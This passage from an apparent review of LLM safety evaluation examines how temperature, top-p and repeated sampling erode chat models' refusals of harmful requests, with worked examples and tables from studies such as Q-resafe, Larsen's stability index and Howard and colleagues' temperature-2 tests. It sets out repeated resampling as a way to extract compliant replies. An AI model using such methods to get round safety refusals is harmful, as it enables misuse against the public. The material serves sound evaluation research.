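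Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2, they fall to the square root of 49, or 7 to 1, and the complying opening has a probability of 12.5%. At T = 0.5, the odds are 49 squared, or 2,401 to 1, and that probability is about 0.04%.

For another request, the complying opening might have a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature now makes the model comply more often:

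| Temperature | Compliance if it starts at 2% | Compliance if it starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 69.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 64.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 55.1% |

Whether a higher temperature raises or lowers compliance therefore depends on whether the model is more likely to open with a refusal or with compliance. A benchmark of harmful requests contains both kinds, so its average compliance rate can rise or fall as the temperature increases. If a model refuses nearly everything, the average should rise, because only a few requests start out with compliance more likely.

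Top-p and top-k can remove an opening altogether. In the first example, the refusing opening's probability alone meets a top-p cutoff of 0.95, so the software discards the complying opening and the model always refuses. In the second, a top-p of 0.5 would discard the refusal. If the software applies temperature before the cutoff, a small change in temperature can have a sudden effect. With top-p at 0.95, the complying opening in the first example has zero probability until the temperature reaches about 1.32, and just above that its probability jumps to 5%.

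If a model had only two possible openings, no temperature could raise the less likely one above 50%. Real models have many possible openings, so the complying ones can together exceed 50%. Suppose one refusing opening has a probability of 0.90 and ten complying openings have 0.01 each. At temperature 2, each probability becomes proportional to its square root, which is about 0.95 for the refusal and 0.1 for each of the others. After normalization, the ten complying openings have a combined probability of 51%, although refusal is still the most likely single opening.

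Refusals do tend to be concentrated in this way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 91 refusals of harmful requests under greedy decoding began "I'm sorry, but I". A helpful answer can start in many ways, such as with a title, a list, a definition or a pleasantry. Raising the temperature should therefore favour compliance more than the two-opening example implies, provided the extra openings lead to coherent text.

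Conversely, greedy decoding can make a model comply with a request that it would usually refuse under sampling, particularly if the request is borderline. If three refusing openings have a probability of 0.2 each and a single complying one has 0.4, the model refuses 60% of the time at temperature 1 but always complies under greedy decoding.

### What happens to the opening in a real model

Howard and colleagues also checked how often sampling changes the opening of a reply. On requests that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the rest refused with different wording. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler components, to identify features associated with refusal. These features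 were active less often in the first few reply tokens at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, while the activity of control features didn't change.

By this count, roughly a fifth of the samples lost the usual refusal opening. Yet in the main results for the same model and benchmark, only 6.6% of replies were not coherent refusals. Most of the samples that started differently must still have refused, so the assumption that the opening determines the whole reply is too strong. A model can still refuse after a different opening, at least when that opening doesn't commit it to helping.

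(The worked example also raises the question of why safety training doesn't eliminate the last 2%. One reason is that the supervised training loss for an opening with probability 0.98 is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, so training gains very little by pushing the probability higher.)

### Q-resafe and its 49 replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested the 2023 finding in *Q-resafe*, a study of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. For each harmful request, they generated 49 replies under different combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k, and kept the one that GPT-4 scored highest.

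The paper reports the attack success rate for each setting changed on two full-precision models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. It calculates this rate by matching strings in the replies.

| Setting | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 9.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 9.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 9.6% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 9.6% |
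| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 10.4% |

The Llama-2 column looks like strong support for the 2023 finding. The model complied with almost no requests at baseline, but it gave harmful replies to between 18% and 30% of them once the decoding settings were varied.

Chen and colleagues give Llama-2's default settings as temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.6. Raising the temperature slightly to 0.95 and lowering it to 0.7 each increased the ASR by more than 25 percentage points, and moving top-p from 0.6 to 0.7 had almost the same effect. Such small changes in different directions are unlikely to each make so much difference on their own. Something common to all six tests more likely explains most of the increase, and the obvious candidate is that the protocol picks the highest-scoring of many replies. It is unclear from the breakdown by setting how this selection affects each figure.

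The string-matching rule probably did not inflate the attack success rate (ASR) much. Rescoring the 4-bit version of Llama-2 with the HarmBench classifier lowered its ASR from 42.4% to 41.5%. This means few of the replies counted as harmful were gibberish or unusual refusals.

Varying the decoding settings barely affected Gemma, whose attack success rate was only 1.2 points higher at its worst setting than at baseline. Quantization had a larger effect. Across the same six settings, the 4-bit version of Gemma had an attack success rate 5.7 to 7.5 points higher than the full-precision model. For Llama-2, 4-bit weights added 4.5 to 17.3 points on top of the effect of varied decoding. This combination is realistic, because people who run open models on their own computers often use quantized weights and may change the decoding settings too.

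Chen and colleagues also give one example in which Llama-2 refused a question about hiding self-harm at its default temperature of 0.9 but answered it at 0.7. They present this as evidence that a small change in settings can bypass safety training, although in the figure's caption they attribute the different response to top-p.

Lowering the temperature can make compliance more likely if the complying opening was already ahead, but the effect is so small that chance is a better explanation. In the 60% example above, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 raises compliance only from 61% to 64%. Both replies were randomly sampled, and two runs at 0.9 could have differed in the same way, so a single pair of replies can't show that temperature caused the difference.

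### Retests on reasoning and fine-tuned models

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied random changes to prompts. It also found that, with 25 tries per prompt, raising the temperature increased the success rate of harmful requests even when the prompt stayed the same.

Reasoning models also seem to become less safe at higher temperatures. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied the decoding settings of two DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers generated five replies to each request and judged them with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier. For the 7B model, the share of requests for which all five replies were safe fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect.

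This measure fails a request if even one reply is unsafe, so more variation between replies could lower the score even if the average reply were just as safe. The samples may also have been small. Jiang and colleagues used sets of 50 or 60 requests for their other tests with random sampling, and at that size a fall of ten percentage points is only five or six requests.

The paper's main results don't show that sampling makes the full DeepSeek-R1 safer. The model gave safe replies to 84.7% of the 310 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark under greedy decoding, and 93.7% of its replies were safe with sampling. But the sampling test used only 60 of those requests, so the difference may come entirely from the choice of requests.

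Extra safety training does not necessarily remove the effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes PreSafe, which trains reasoning models to decide, before they start reasoning, whether a request is safe. The ASR of the two models trained this way still tended to rise with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, the ASR rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, which fits the worked example, since widening the cutoff adds very little probability when a few tokens already hold most of it.

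Results for fine-tuned models were less consistent. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions left out. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. They used an automatic judge to measure the share of requests that each model substantially fulfilled.

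The Llama-based models always had a higher average harmfulness score at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped considerably, so a researcher who had trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion. After four rounds of training on Dolly, for example, Llama's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models.

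These models already complied with a large share of the requests, so many requests probably resembled the 60% example, in which sampling produces more refusals than greedy decoding. Gains and losses in refusals could then roughly cancel out, as they may have for Mistral. The test was also fairly mild, because at temperature 0.7 Fraser and colleagues used min-p sampling with a value of 0.1, which discards any token whose probability is less than a tenth of the leading token's. This would have removed a complying opening with a probability of 2%. They note that harmful replies might increase further at temperatures above 0.7.

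### Newer models at temperature 2

The most thorough recent test used much higher temperatures. Howard and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperatures up to 2.0 in seven open models, including several from the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families. Such temperatures used to produce mostly nonsense, because they give too much probability to the many unlikely tokens. Newer methods of excluding those tokens, including min-p, adapt to how spread out the probabilities are and can keep the text coherent. High temperatures are therefore now practical for creative writing and for generating several different solutions to a problem.

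The researchers collected 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks and identified those that each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten replies to each refused prompt at temperature 2 and measured how many were still coherent refusals. Three safety classifiers labelled the replies by majority vote.

| Model | JailbreakBench | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
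| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.1% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 90.4% | 88.3% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 97.9% | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.1% |

On average, 91.9% of the refusals remained. Every model lost some, and neither size nor age seems to protect a model reliably. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost the most, and Gemma-4-12B lost the fewest.

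The other 8.1% of replies were not all harmful. Some were incoherent, which the measure also counts as a lost refusal. About half of the prompts in the full collection were ones a model should answer. The test included any of these that a model had wrongly refused, and losing such a refusal is an improvement.

Refusal looks less reliable when a user can try repeatedly. Across ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. These replies could include useful answers to harmless prompts.

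Among prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful. High temperature seems to be dangerous mainly for requests the model would otherwise have refused.

These results support a weaker version of the 2023 finding. Temperature alone still removes some refusals from models released years later, but removing about one in twelve took a setting of 2.0, far above the usual defaults. The results are also a better guide to the effect of temperature than the Llama-2 figures in *Q-resafe*, because each model kept the same cut throughout and the average counts every sampled reply, not only the worst ones.

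### Why one default setting can hide the problem

Developers who test a model before release need to choose some decoding settings, and the recommended ones are a natural choice. Those recommendations differ considerably. Klerings and colleagues used the following settings in the study of grammatical form described earlier, taking each developer's recommendations from Hugging Face where they existed:

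| Model family | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Olmo-3, Tulu-3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.95 | – |
| Apertus | 0.8 | 0.90 | – |
| Gemma-3 | – | 0.95 | 64 |
| Families with no recommendation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 |

Even closely related models can have different defaults. Jiang and colleagues list a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, but a temperature of 1 for the full R1 model in DeepSeek's API.

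For the earlier request with a 2% chance of a complying opening, top-p removes that opening under every recommendation in the table, because the refusing opening alone has enough probability to reach the cutoff. (For Gemma-3, this assumes that the missing temperature means 1.) The developer therefore measures a compliance rate of exactly zero, however many times they repeat the test. Under the settings in the last row, the same model complies one time in fifty. At temperature 2 with no top-p cutoff, it complies one time in eight.

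A deployer can end up with the looser settings without choosing them, because the server's defaults may replace the developer's recommended values. An application may also let users set the temperature.

Greedy tests are similarly limited because they show which opening is more likely but not by how much. A model that would refuse a request 98% of the time at temperature 1 looks the same as one that would refuse it 51% of the time. At temperature 2, the first would comply with 12.5% of such requests and the second with nearly half. Conversely, a test at temperature 1 can miss requests that a greedy deployment would comply with every time.

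Safety studies, too, often test each model with only one set of decoding settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) runs every open model at its suggested settings on every dataset, with temperatures ranging from 0.6 for one Qwen3-Next model to 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. This is a sensible way to compare models as their developers intended people to use them, but it can't separate a model's tendency to refuse from the effect of its settings, or show what happens when someone changes them.

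Temperature differences also complicate comparisons between studies. Fraser and colleagues point out that the papers behind various safety benchmarks used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0. A model could therefore score differently on two benchmarks with equally difficult requests, partly because of the temperature. They recommend testing safety at all the settings that users can reach, including some extreme combinations. For an open model, that range has practically no upper limit, so a developer would still have to decide how much of it to test.

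## The case that decoding settings change consistency more than the average

Howard and colleagues saw models lose about one refusal in twelve at a temperature of 2, but few deployments use that setting. The developers' recommendations listed earlier mostly lie between 0.6 and 1. Several recent studies suggest that decoding settings in this range barely change the average compliance rate but make the model less consistent, so it may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next.

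An average can hold steady while many individual answers change. Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests. At temperature 1, a model complies 2% of the time with each of 95 requests and 60% of the time with each of the other five, like the two example requests in the previous section. Under greedy decoding, it always refuses the 95 and always complies with the five, so the average compliance rate is about 5% in both cases.

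| Measure | Greedy | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that comply | 5% | 4.9% |
| Requests with both refusal and compliance in five replies | 0% | 13.7% |
| Requests with at least one compliant reply in 49 | 5% | 64.7% |

Sampling makes the model slightly less safe on 95 requests and much safer on five, and these changes cancel out in the first row. But with sampling, about one request in seven gets both refusals and compliant replies within five tries. Someone who sent every request 49 times would get at least one compliant reply to nearly two-thirds of them.

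### Larsen's 70,080 replies

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) looked for this pattern in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, as written and without jailbreaks. Each model received every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds at each, and with top-p and top-k off. The seed initializes the random draws used in sampling, so changing it alone normally produces a different reply. This gave 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

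Larsen summarizes the replies to a request p in a Safety Stability Index:

SSI(p) = max_c n_c / N

Here n_c is the number of replies with label c, and N is the total number of replies. The index is 1 if all replies have the same label and about 1/3 if they split evenly among the three labels. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 replies share the most common label. A flip is a weaker condition, since one reply with a different label is enough. A request with 19 refusals and one partial answer counts as a flip but has an index of 0.95.

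Over all 20 replies, between 18.4% and 27.7% of requests flipped, depending on the model, but only 6.7% to 12.0% were unstable. Most flips were therefore occasional departures from a clear majority. The share of requests that flipped among the five replies at a single temperature rose as follows:

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
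| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Flips became more than four times as common in Llama between temperatures 0 and 1. In Qwen3, nearly all of the increase came between 0 and 0.3. Averaged over the four models, the stability index fell from 0.977 to 0.942. The decline is far too consistent to be chance, but it is small because the models refuse most requests every time at any of these temperatures.

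Compliance did not rise along with the flips. It was lowest at temperature 1.0, where 3.0% of replies complied, compared with about 6% across all temperatures, as calculated from the paper's other figures. Larsen suggests that replies at high temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request, but this is hard to check because the judge had no label for incoherent replies. Sampling could also lower compliance by introducing refusals to requests that the model usually answers, as it does for five of the requests in the invented example. Under either explanation, the result counts against the idea that raising the temperature to 1 makes these models comply more often overall.

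Results for the average are mixed. Fraser and colleagues found more harmful replies at temperature 0.7 than at 0 in their fine-tuned Llama models, but not in their Mistral models.

### How much of the flipping comes from the model

Some of the flips need another explanation, because 5% to 12% of requests flipped even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should give the same reply with every seed. Part of the explanation is that the replies still varied. Llama gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the variation to rounding in the graphics processors while the server handled requests in batches. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the reply then differs.

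Whether greedy decoding produces the same text on every run seems to depend on the serving setup. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 greedy replies from each of two smaller models on an Apple computer and got identical text every time.

The judge also caused some of the flips. Larsen checked whether the judge had labelled replies consistently when all five greedy replies to a request were identical. It had given mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen2.5. At least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 greedy flips came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. The true number could be higher, since this check only covers requests with identical replies.

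A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labelled the replies from Llama and Qwen2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Because most replies are refusals, two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Haiku labelled 940 replies as compliance that the Llama judge labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only six times. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen notes that this drop is not a clean estimate of the judges' errors, because judges tend to disagree on borderline replies, which a model with unstable refusals would also produce.

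Many flips don't involve full compliance. The average flip rate over the four models drops from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The 11.4% figure is the better one for a deployer worried about complete answers to harmful requests.

Copyright requests make up a large part of the remaining instability. The benchmark requests carried no category labels, so Larsen sorted them by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted material. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Of the replies to the copyright requests, 45.9% complied fully. Larsen's explanation is that the models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful, whereas safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm. In an exploratory analysis of the wording, requests with obviously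 harmful words such as "bomb" tended to be a little more stable, which fits this explanation.

(The category figures are approximate. By these percentages, copyright, hacking and misinformation requests together account for 132 unstable requests. The highest total for any model and judge in the paper is about 125, so some requests may fall into more than one category.)

Copyright requests can't account for all the flips, though. Even if all 112 of them flipped, about 14% of the other 764 requests would also have to flip to produce the average rate of 24.9%. Still, a reader concerned mainly about weapons or fraud should expect less inconsistency than in the headline figures.

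### What one reply per request can show

Many safety tests collect a single reply to each request. To estimate how reliable that is, Larsen compared the labels on small samples of Llama's replies with the most common label among all its replies to the same request. The Llama judge assigned the labels. Each column except the last uses the five replies at one temperature as the reference. The last column combines all four temperatures, so its reference is 20 replies.

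| Replies sampled | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

With ten replies from all temperatures, agreement reached 97.8%. These figures are slightly inflated because the sampled replies are also part of the reference. This overlap matters most at a single temperature, where there are only five replies and any three of them form a majority.

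Single-reply agreement, in the first row, equals the average stability index across requests, as long as the same judge supplies the labels. If 17 of 20 replies to a request are refusals, the request's index is 17/20, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen reply matches the most common label.

At temperature 1.0, a single reply gives the wrong label for about 10% of requests, or 85 of the 876. Larsen warns that people using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about a model. This is a danger for conclusions about individual requests, but much less so for the average. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of departing from the usual label, the number of departures varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about nine requests, or one percentage point. Departures in opposite directions also partly cancel. A benchmark of this size can therefore mislabel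 dozens of requests and still estimate the overall compliance rate quite well. With only 50 requests, the standard deviation would be about four points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

Taking the most common label as the truth makes sense for measuring a model's usual behaviour. But if a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, this method treats refusal as the correct answer and the compliant reply as an error, even though that reply may be the most important result for a safety test.

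### Flips and averages in other experiments

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested nine chat models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, collecting about 322,000 replies, which a panel of six models judged. In the more vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only slightly. They conclude that safety claims about higher temperatures should include a measure of stability across several replies.

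The 53.0% figure is the peak for vulnerable models, so it is weak evidence about the typical model. It is also not directly comparable with Larsen's rates, because flip rates depend on the requests, the labels and the number of replies collected. Collecting more replies per request gives more chances for one to differ.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's replies to 100 prompts from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark many times at different temperatures and estimated each prompt's chance of success per reply. The average chance stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose.

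The decoding formulas predict this, since raising the temperature pulls probabilities near 0 and near 1 towards the middle. If q is the probability that one reply complies, two independent replies get different labels with probability 2q(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest when q = 0.5. Flips therefore become more common whether q rises from 0 or falls from 1, while increases and decreases in q across prompts offset each other in the average.

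The average stays flat only if changes in each direction roughly balance, and they can't do so indefinitely in a model that refuses nearly everything. This is consistent with the exception for the highest temperatures and with the loss of refusals that Howard and colleagues measured at temperature 2.

### Changed labels without a changed rate

If labels change so easily, comparing two configurations request by request can mislead us about what a setting does. Kaya distinguishes "churn", the share of requests whose label differs between two configurations, from "shift", the difference between their overall rates of harmful replies. If 50 replies change from refusal to compliance and 50 change the other way, 100 requests count toward the churn, but the shift is zero.

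Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with copies that store their weights in fewer bits. In the main test, each model received 562 harmful requests and used greedy decoding to continue a reply whose first eight tokens were a prefilled compliant opening. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged whether each reply went on to give harmful content.

An 8-bit copy is nearly indistinguishable from the original by ordinary measures of quality. It assigns almost exactly the same probabilities to reference text. Even so, most of its replies differed from the original's at some point:

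| Model | Replies identical to the original's | Changed labels | Shift in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

None of the shifts was statistically distinguishable from zero. For Qwen2.5-3B, 54 labels changed, about 29 towards harmful content and 25 away from it. Kaya's explanation is that many replies with a compliant opening are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so tiny changes to the weights can alter an early token and send the reply in either direction.

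Churn alone can't show whether a model has become less safe. The 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same churn, with 101 and 104 changed labels. In Qwen2.5-3B, 68 of the changes were towards harmful content and 33 were away from it, which is far too uneven to be chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, the changes split evenly and the rate of harmful content stayed the same.

Kaya also measured churn with no change to the model or its settings. Two sampled runs of the same full-precision weights, at a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, gave different labels on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Any comparison of decoding settings needs to account for differences of this size. They also make it easy to find a request that a model refuses at one temperature and answers at another, like the question about self-harm in *Q-resafe*, even if temperature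 has no effect.

The prefilled opening probably makes these percentages higher than in ordinary use. Most of the replies in Larsen's study were firm refusals with little chance of changing. Labelling is also a weak point. Kaya checked a sample of replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 78% to 90% of them, depending on the model. Many disagreements involved replies cut off at the 128-token limit just as the model started to comply. However, the distinction between churn and shift doesn't depend on the exact rates.

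### How few tokens an aligned model has to choose from

Another, more general reason to expect decoding settings to matter less in chat models is that chat training, including safety training, concentrates probability on fewer tokens. If one token has almost all the probability, a moderate change in temperature or top-p has little effect on which token the software picks.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a quantity they call the branching factor:

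B = exp( H(Y | x) / N )

H(Y | x) is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's possible replies Y to a prompt x, and N is the length of the reply in tokens. The branching factor B can be read as the effective number of choices per token. It would be 3 for a model that always chose evenly among three tokens and 1 for a model that always had only one possible next token.

Yang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, among others. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the chat models. The difference was greatest at the start of the reply, where the branching factor could be about 12 in the base model and 1.2 in the chat model. The researchers argue that chat models are less sensitive to the decoding method because it has few plausible tokens to remove.

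The branching factor also tended to fall as a reply got longer. This suggests that a model's possible continuations vary most near the beginning of a reply, where refusal is mostly decided.

The main experiments measured how varied the models' outputs were on ordinary tasks such as exam questions, news writing, stories and random strings. They don't show how concentrated the probabilities are after a harmful request, so the results may not apply to refusal.

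A branching factor near 1 is also compatible with occasional compliance. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5% has an effective number of only 1.22. If the less likely token started a compliant reply, the model could comply with one request in twenty. The branching factor could fail to reflect this at all, because Yang and colleagues applied a top-p cutoff of 0.9 before calculating it. In this example, the cutoff would discard the 5% token and leave a branching factor of exactly 1.

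Concentration is therefore a good explanation for why the average reply changes little at moderate settings, but it is much less reassuring about rare replies, which matter most when someone can keep trying.

### Counting the average reply or any reply

Much of the dispute with the 2023 finding is about what counts as a success. Larsen's compliance rate counts every reply equally, but in the 49-reply test in *Q-resafe*, a request counted against the model if its highest-scoring reply was harmful. Both kinds of result are called ASR, even though they measure different things.

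Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial. A three-year survival rate for one treatment and a two-year survival rate for another may both be accurate, but comparing them wouldn't show which treatment is better. Likewise, comparing an average over single replies for one model or decoding setting with a success rate over 49 tries for another can't show which is safer.

If a model has a 2% chance of complying on each reply, the formula given earlier puts the chance of at least one compliant reply at about 10% over five independent tries and 63% over 49. The model's behaviour on each try is the same in both cases.

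*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be without any change of settings. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models in *Q-resafe*, on 50 requests from AdvBench. They ran it at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a harmful reply. When they sent each unchanged request 100 times, a judge based on StrongREJECT's scoring instructions found at least one successful reply for half of the requests. Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases found at least one for every request.

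Finding no compliance in one reply to each of 50 requests is therefore weak evidence of safety. A model that complied in 1% of its replies to every request would pass such a test about 60% of the time, but if it replied 100 times to each request, it would comply at least once with about 63% of them.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful, it will flag at least one reply in 100 tries for 63% of requests, even if the model refuses every time. Some replies in the Llama-2 experiment were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which could explain much of the gap between the two judges. The 50% figure also depends on an automatic judge, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the published accuracy checks for StrongREJECT don't cover their version, which uses a different model.

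Applying the formula to a whole benchmark can overstate the success rate over repeated tries, because requests differ greatly. If every request has a 2% chance of a compliant reply on each try, 63% of requests would produce one within 49 tries. The average compliance rate would also be 2% if the model always answered two requests in 100 and always refused the rest, but then the success rate would stay at 2% however many times anyone tried. For independent replies and a given average, the success rate is highest when every request has the same chance, so 63% is an upper limit.

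Larsen's data are much closer to the unequal case. Of the 3,504 combinations of a model and a request, 454 had at least one fully compliant reply among the 20. That is 13%, or about twice the average compliance rate of roughly 6%. If every request had carried the same 6% risk on every reply, the formula would give more than 70%. (The five greedy replies were not really independent tries, but leaving them out would still give about 60%.)

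Among those 454 combinations, the median expected number of queries needed to get a compliant reply was two. Larsen fairly presents this as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. But an expected two queries also means a compliance rate of about one in two. The model often complied with many of these requests, so even a test with one reply per request would have caught a good number of them.

The results of Howard and colleagues at temperature 2 also suggest that some prompts are more likely than others to lose their refusal. If every prompt had the average risk of 8.1% per reply, 57% of prompts would have lost their refusal at least once in ten replies, but the highest share for any model was 38.2%. The comparison is rough because only the 8.1% includes incoherent replies.

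These results make the two views largely compatible. For temperatures up to about 1, most of the evidence supports the claim that decoding settings affect the average reply only slightly. These settings can still expose harmful answers to anyone who gets many tries, because with sampling each repeated request is a new draw, and even a small chance of compliance can eventually produce a harmful answer.

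### Which measure fits which deployment

The average per reply suits a service where people usually ask only once, such as a customer-service assistant. If the assistant receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and complies with 2% of them, the operator should expect about 200 harmful replies, whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of request. Flips matter less here, though users may find it odd or unfair when the same question gets different answers.

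If a chat application has a button for generating another reply, a safety test should measure the chance of getting at least one compliant reply in a realistic number of tries. With a 2% chance per reply, five tries raise the chance to about 10%, well below the 63% for 49 tries. An interface that accepts automated requests makes hundreds of tries easy, and at the same rate, 200 tries would almost certainly produce a compliant reply. Limiting requests or suspending accounts that repeat harmful ones would reduce the number of tries the test needs to cover.

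Users of open models can make practically unlimited tries, so the any-success rate is more relevant than the average for deliberate misuse. It still understates what a determined person can do because, as Kaya notes, someone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. The average is the better guide to what ordinary users will see when they run such a model on their own computers.

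Some systems generate several replies and show the user only one. Their operators need to measure that final output, because neither the average compliance rate nor the any-success rate of the individual replies necessarily describes it. If a system picks the most detailed of ten replies, it may tend to pick the only compliant one, which would bring its ordinary compliance rate close to the any-success rate. Taking the majority of three replies would reduce a 2% chance of compliance to about 0.1% but raise a 60% chance to about 65%.

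Whether the average is sufficient also depends on how much harm a single answer can do. One accurate set of instructions for a weapon could do serious damage, so a low average is not reassuring if a user can get those instructions by asking repeatedly. A request for song lyrics that succeeds once in 50 tries is a much smaller problem, and the average is usually sufficient for requests like that.

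## Whether deployment should use the template the model was tuned on

Companies often fine-tune a released chat model on examples of their own task before they deploy it. They have to choose a format for the tuning examples and a format for deployment. The usual advice is to use the same format for both, because a model does best on inputs that resemble its training data, and a mismatch may reduce the benefit of tuning. Lyu and colleagues note that the official tuning code for public models usually does this.

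Tuning a safe model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and this may be an exception to the rule that deployment should use the tuning format. "Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning" recommends leaving the safety prompt out of the tuning examples and adding it in deployment, a strategy it calls "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". In its experiments, this deliberate difference preserved most of the model's refusals.

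### Llama-2 tuned on school mathematics

Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the GSM8K training problems for six epochs, separately in each of the five formats described earlier, from plain text to chat tokens with Meta's safety prompt. They then tested every tuned model in all five formats and averaged the results over three tuning runs with different random seeds. The ASR is again the share of replies that GPT-4 gave the top harm score.

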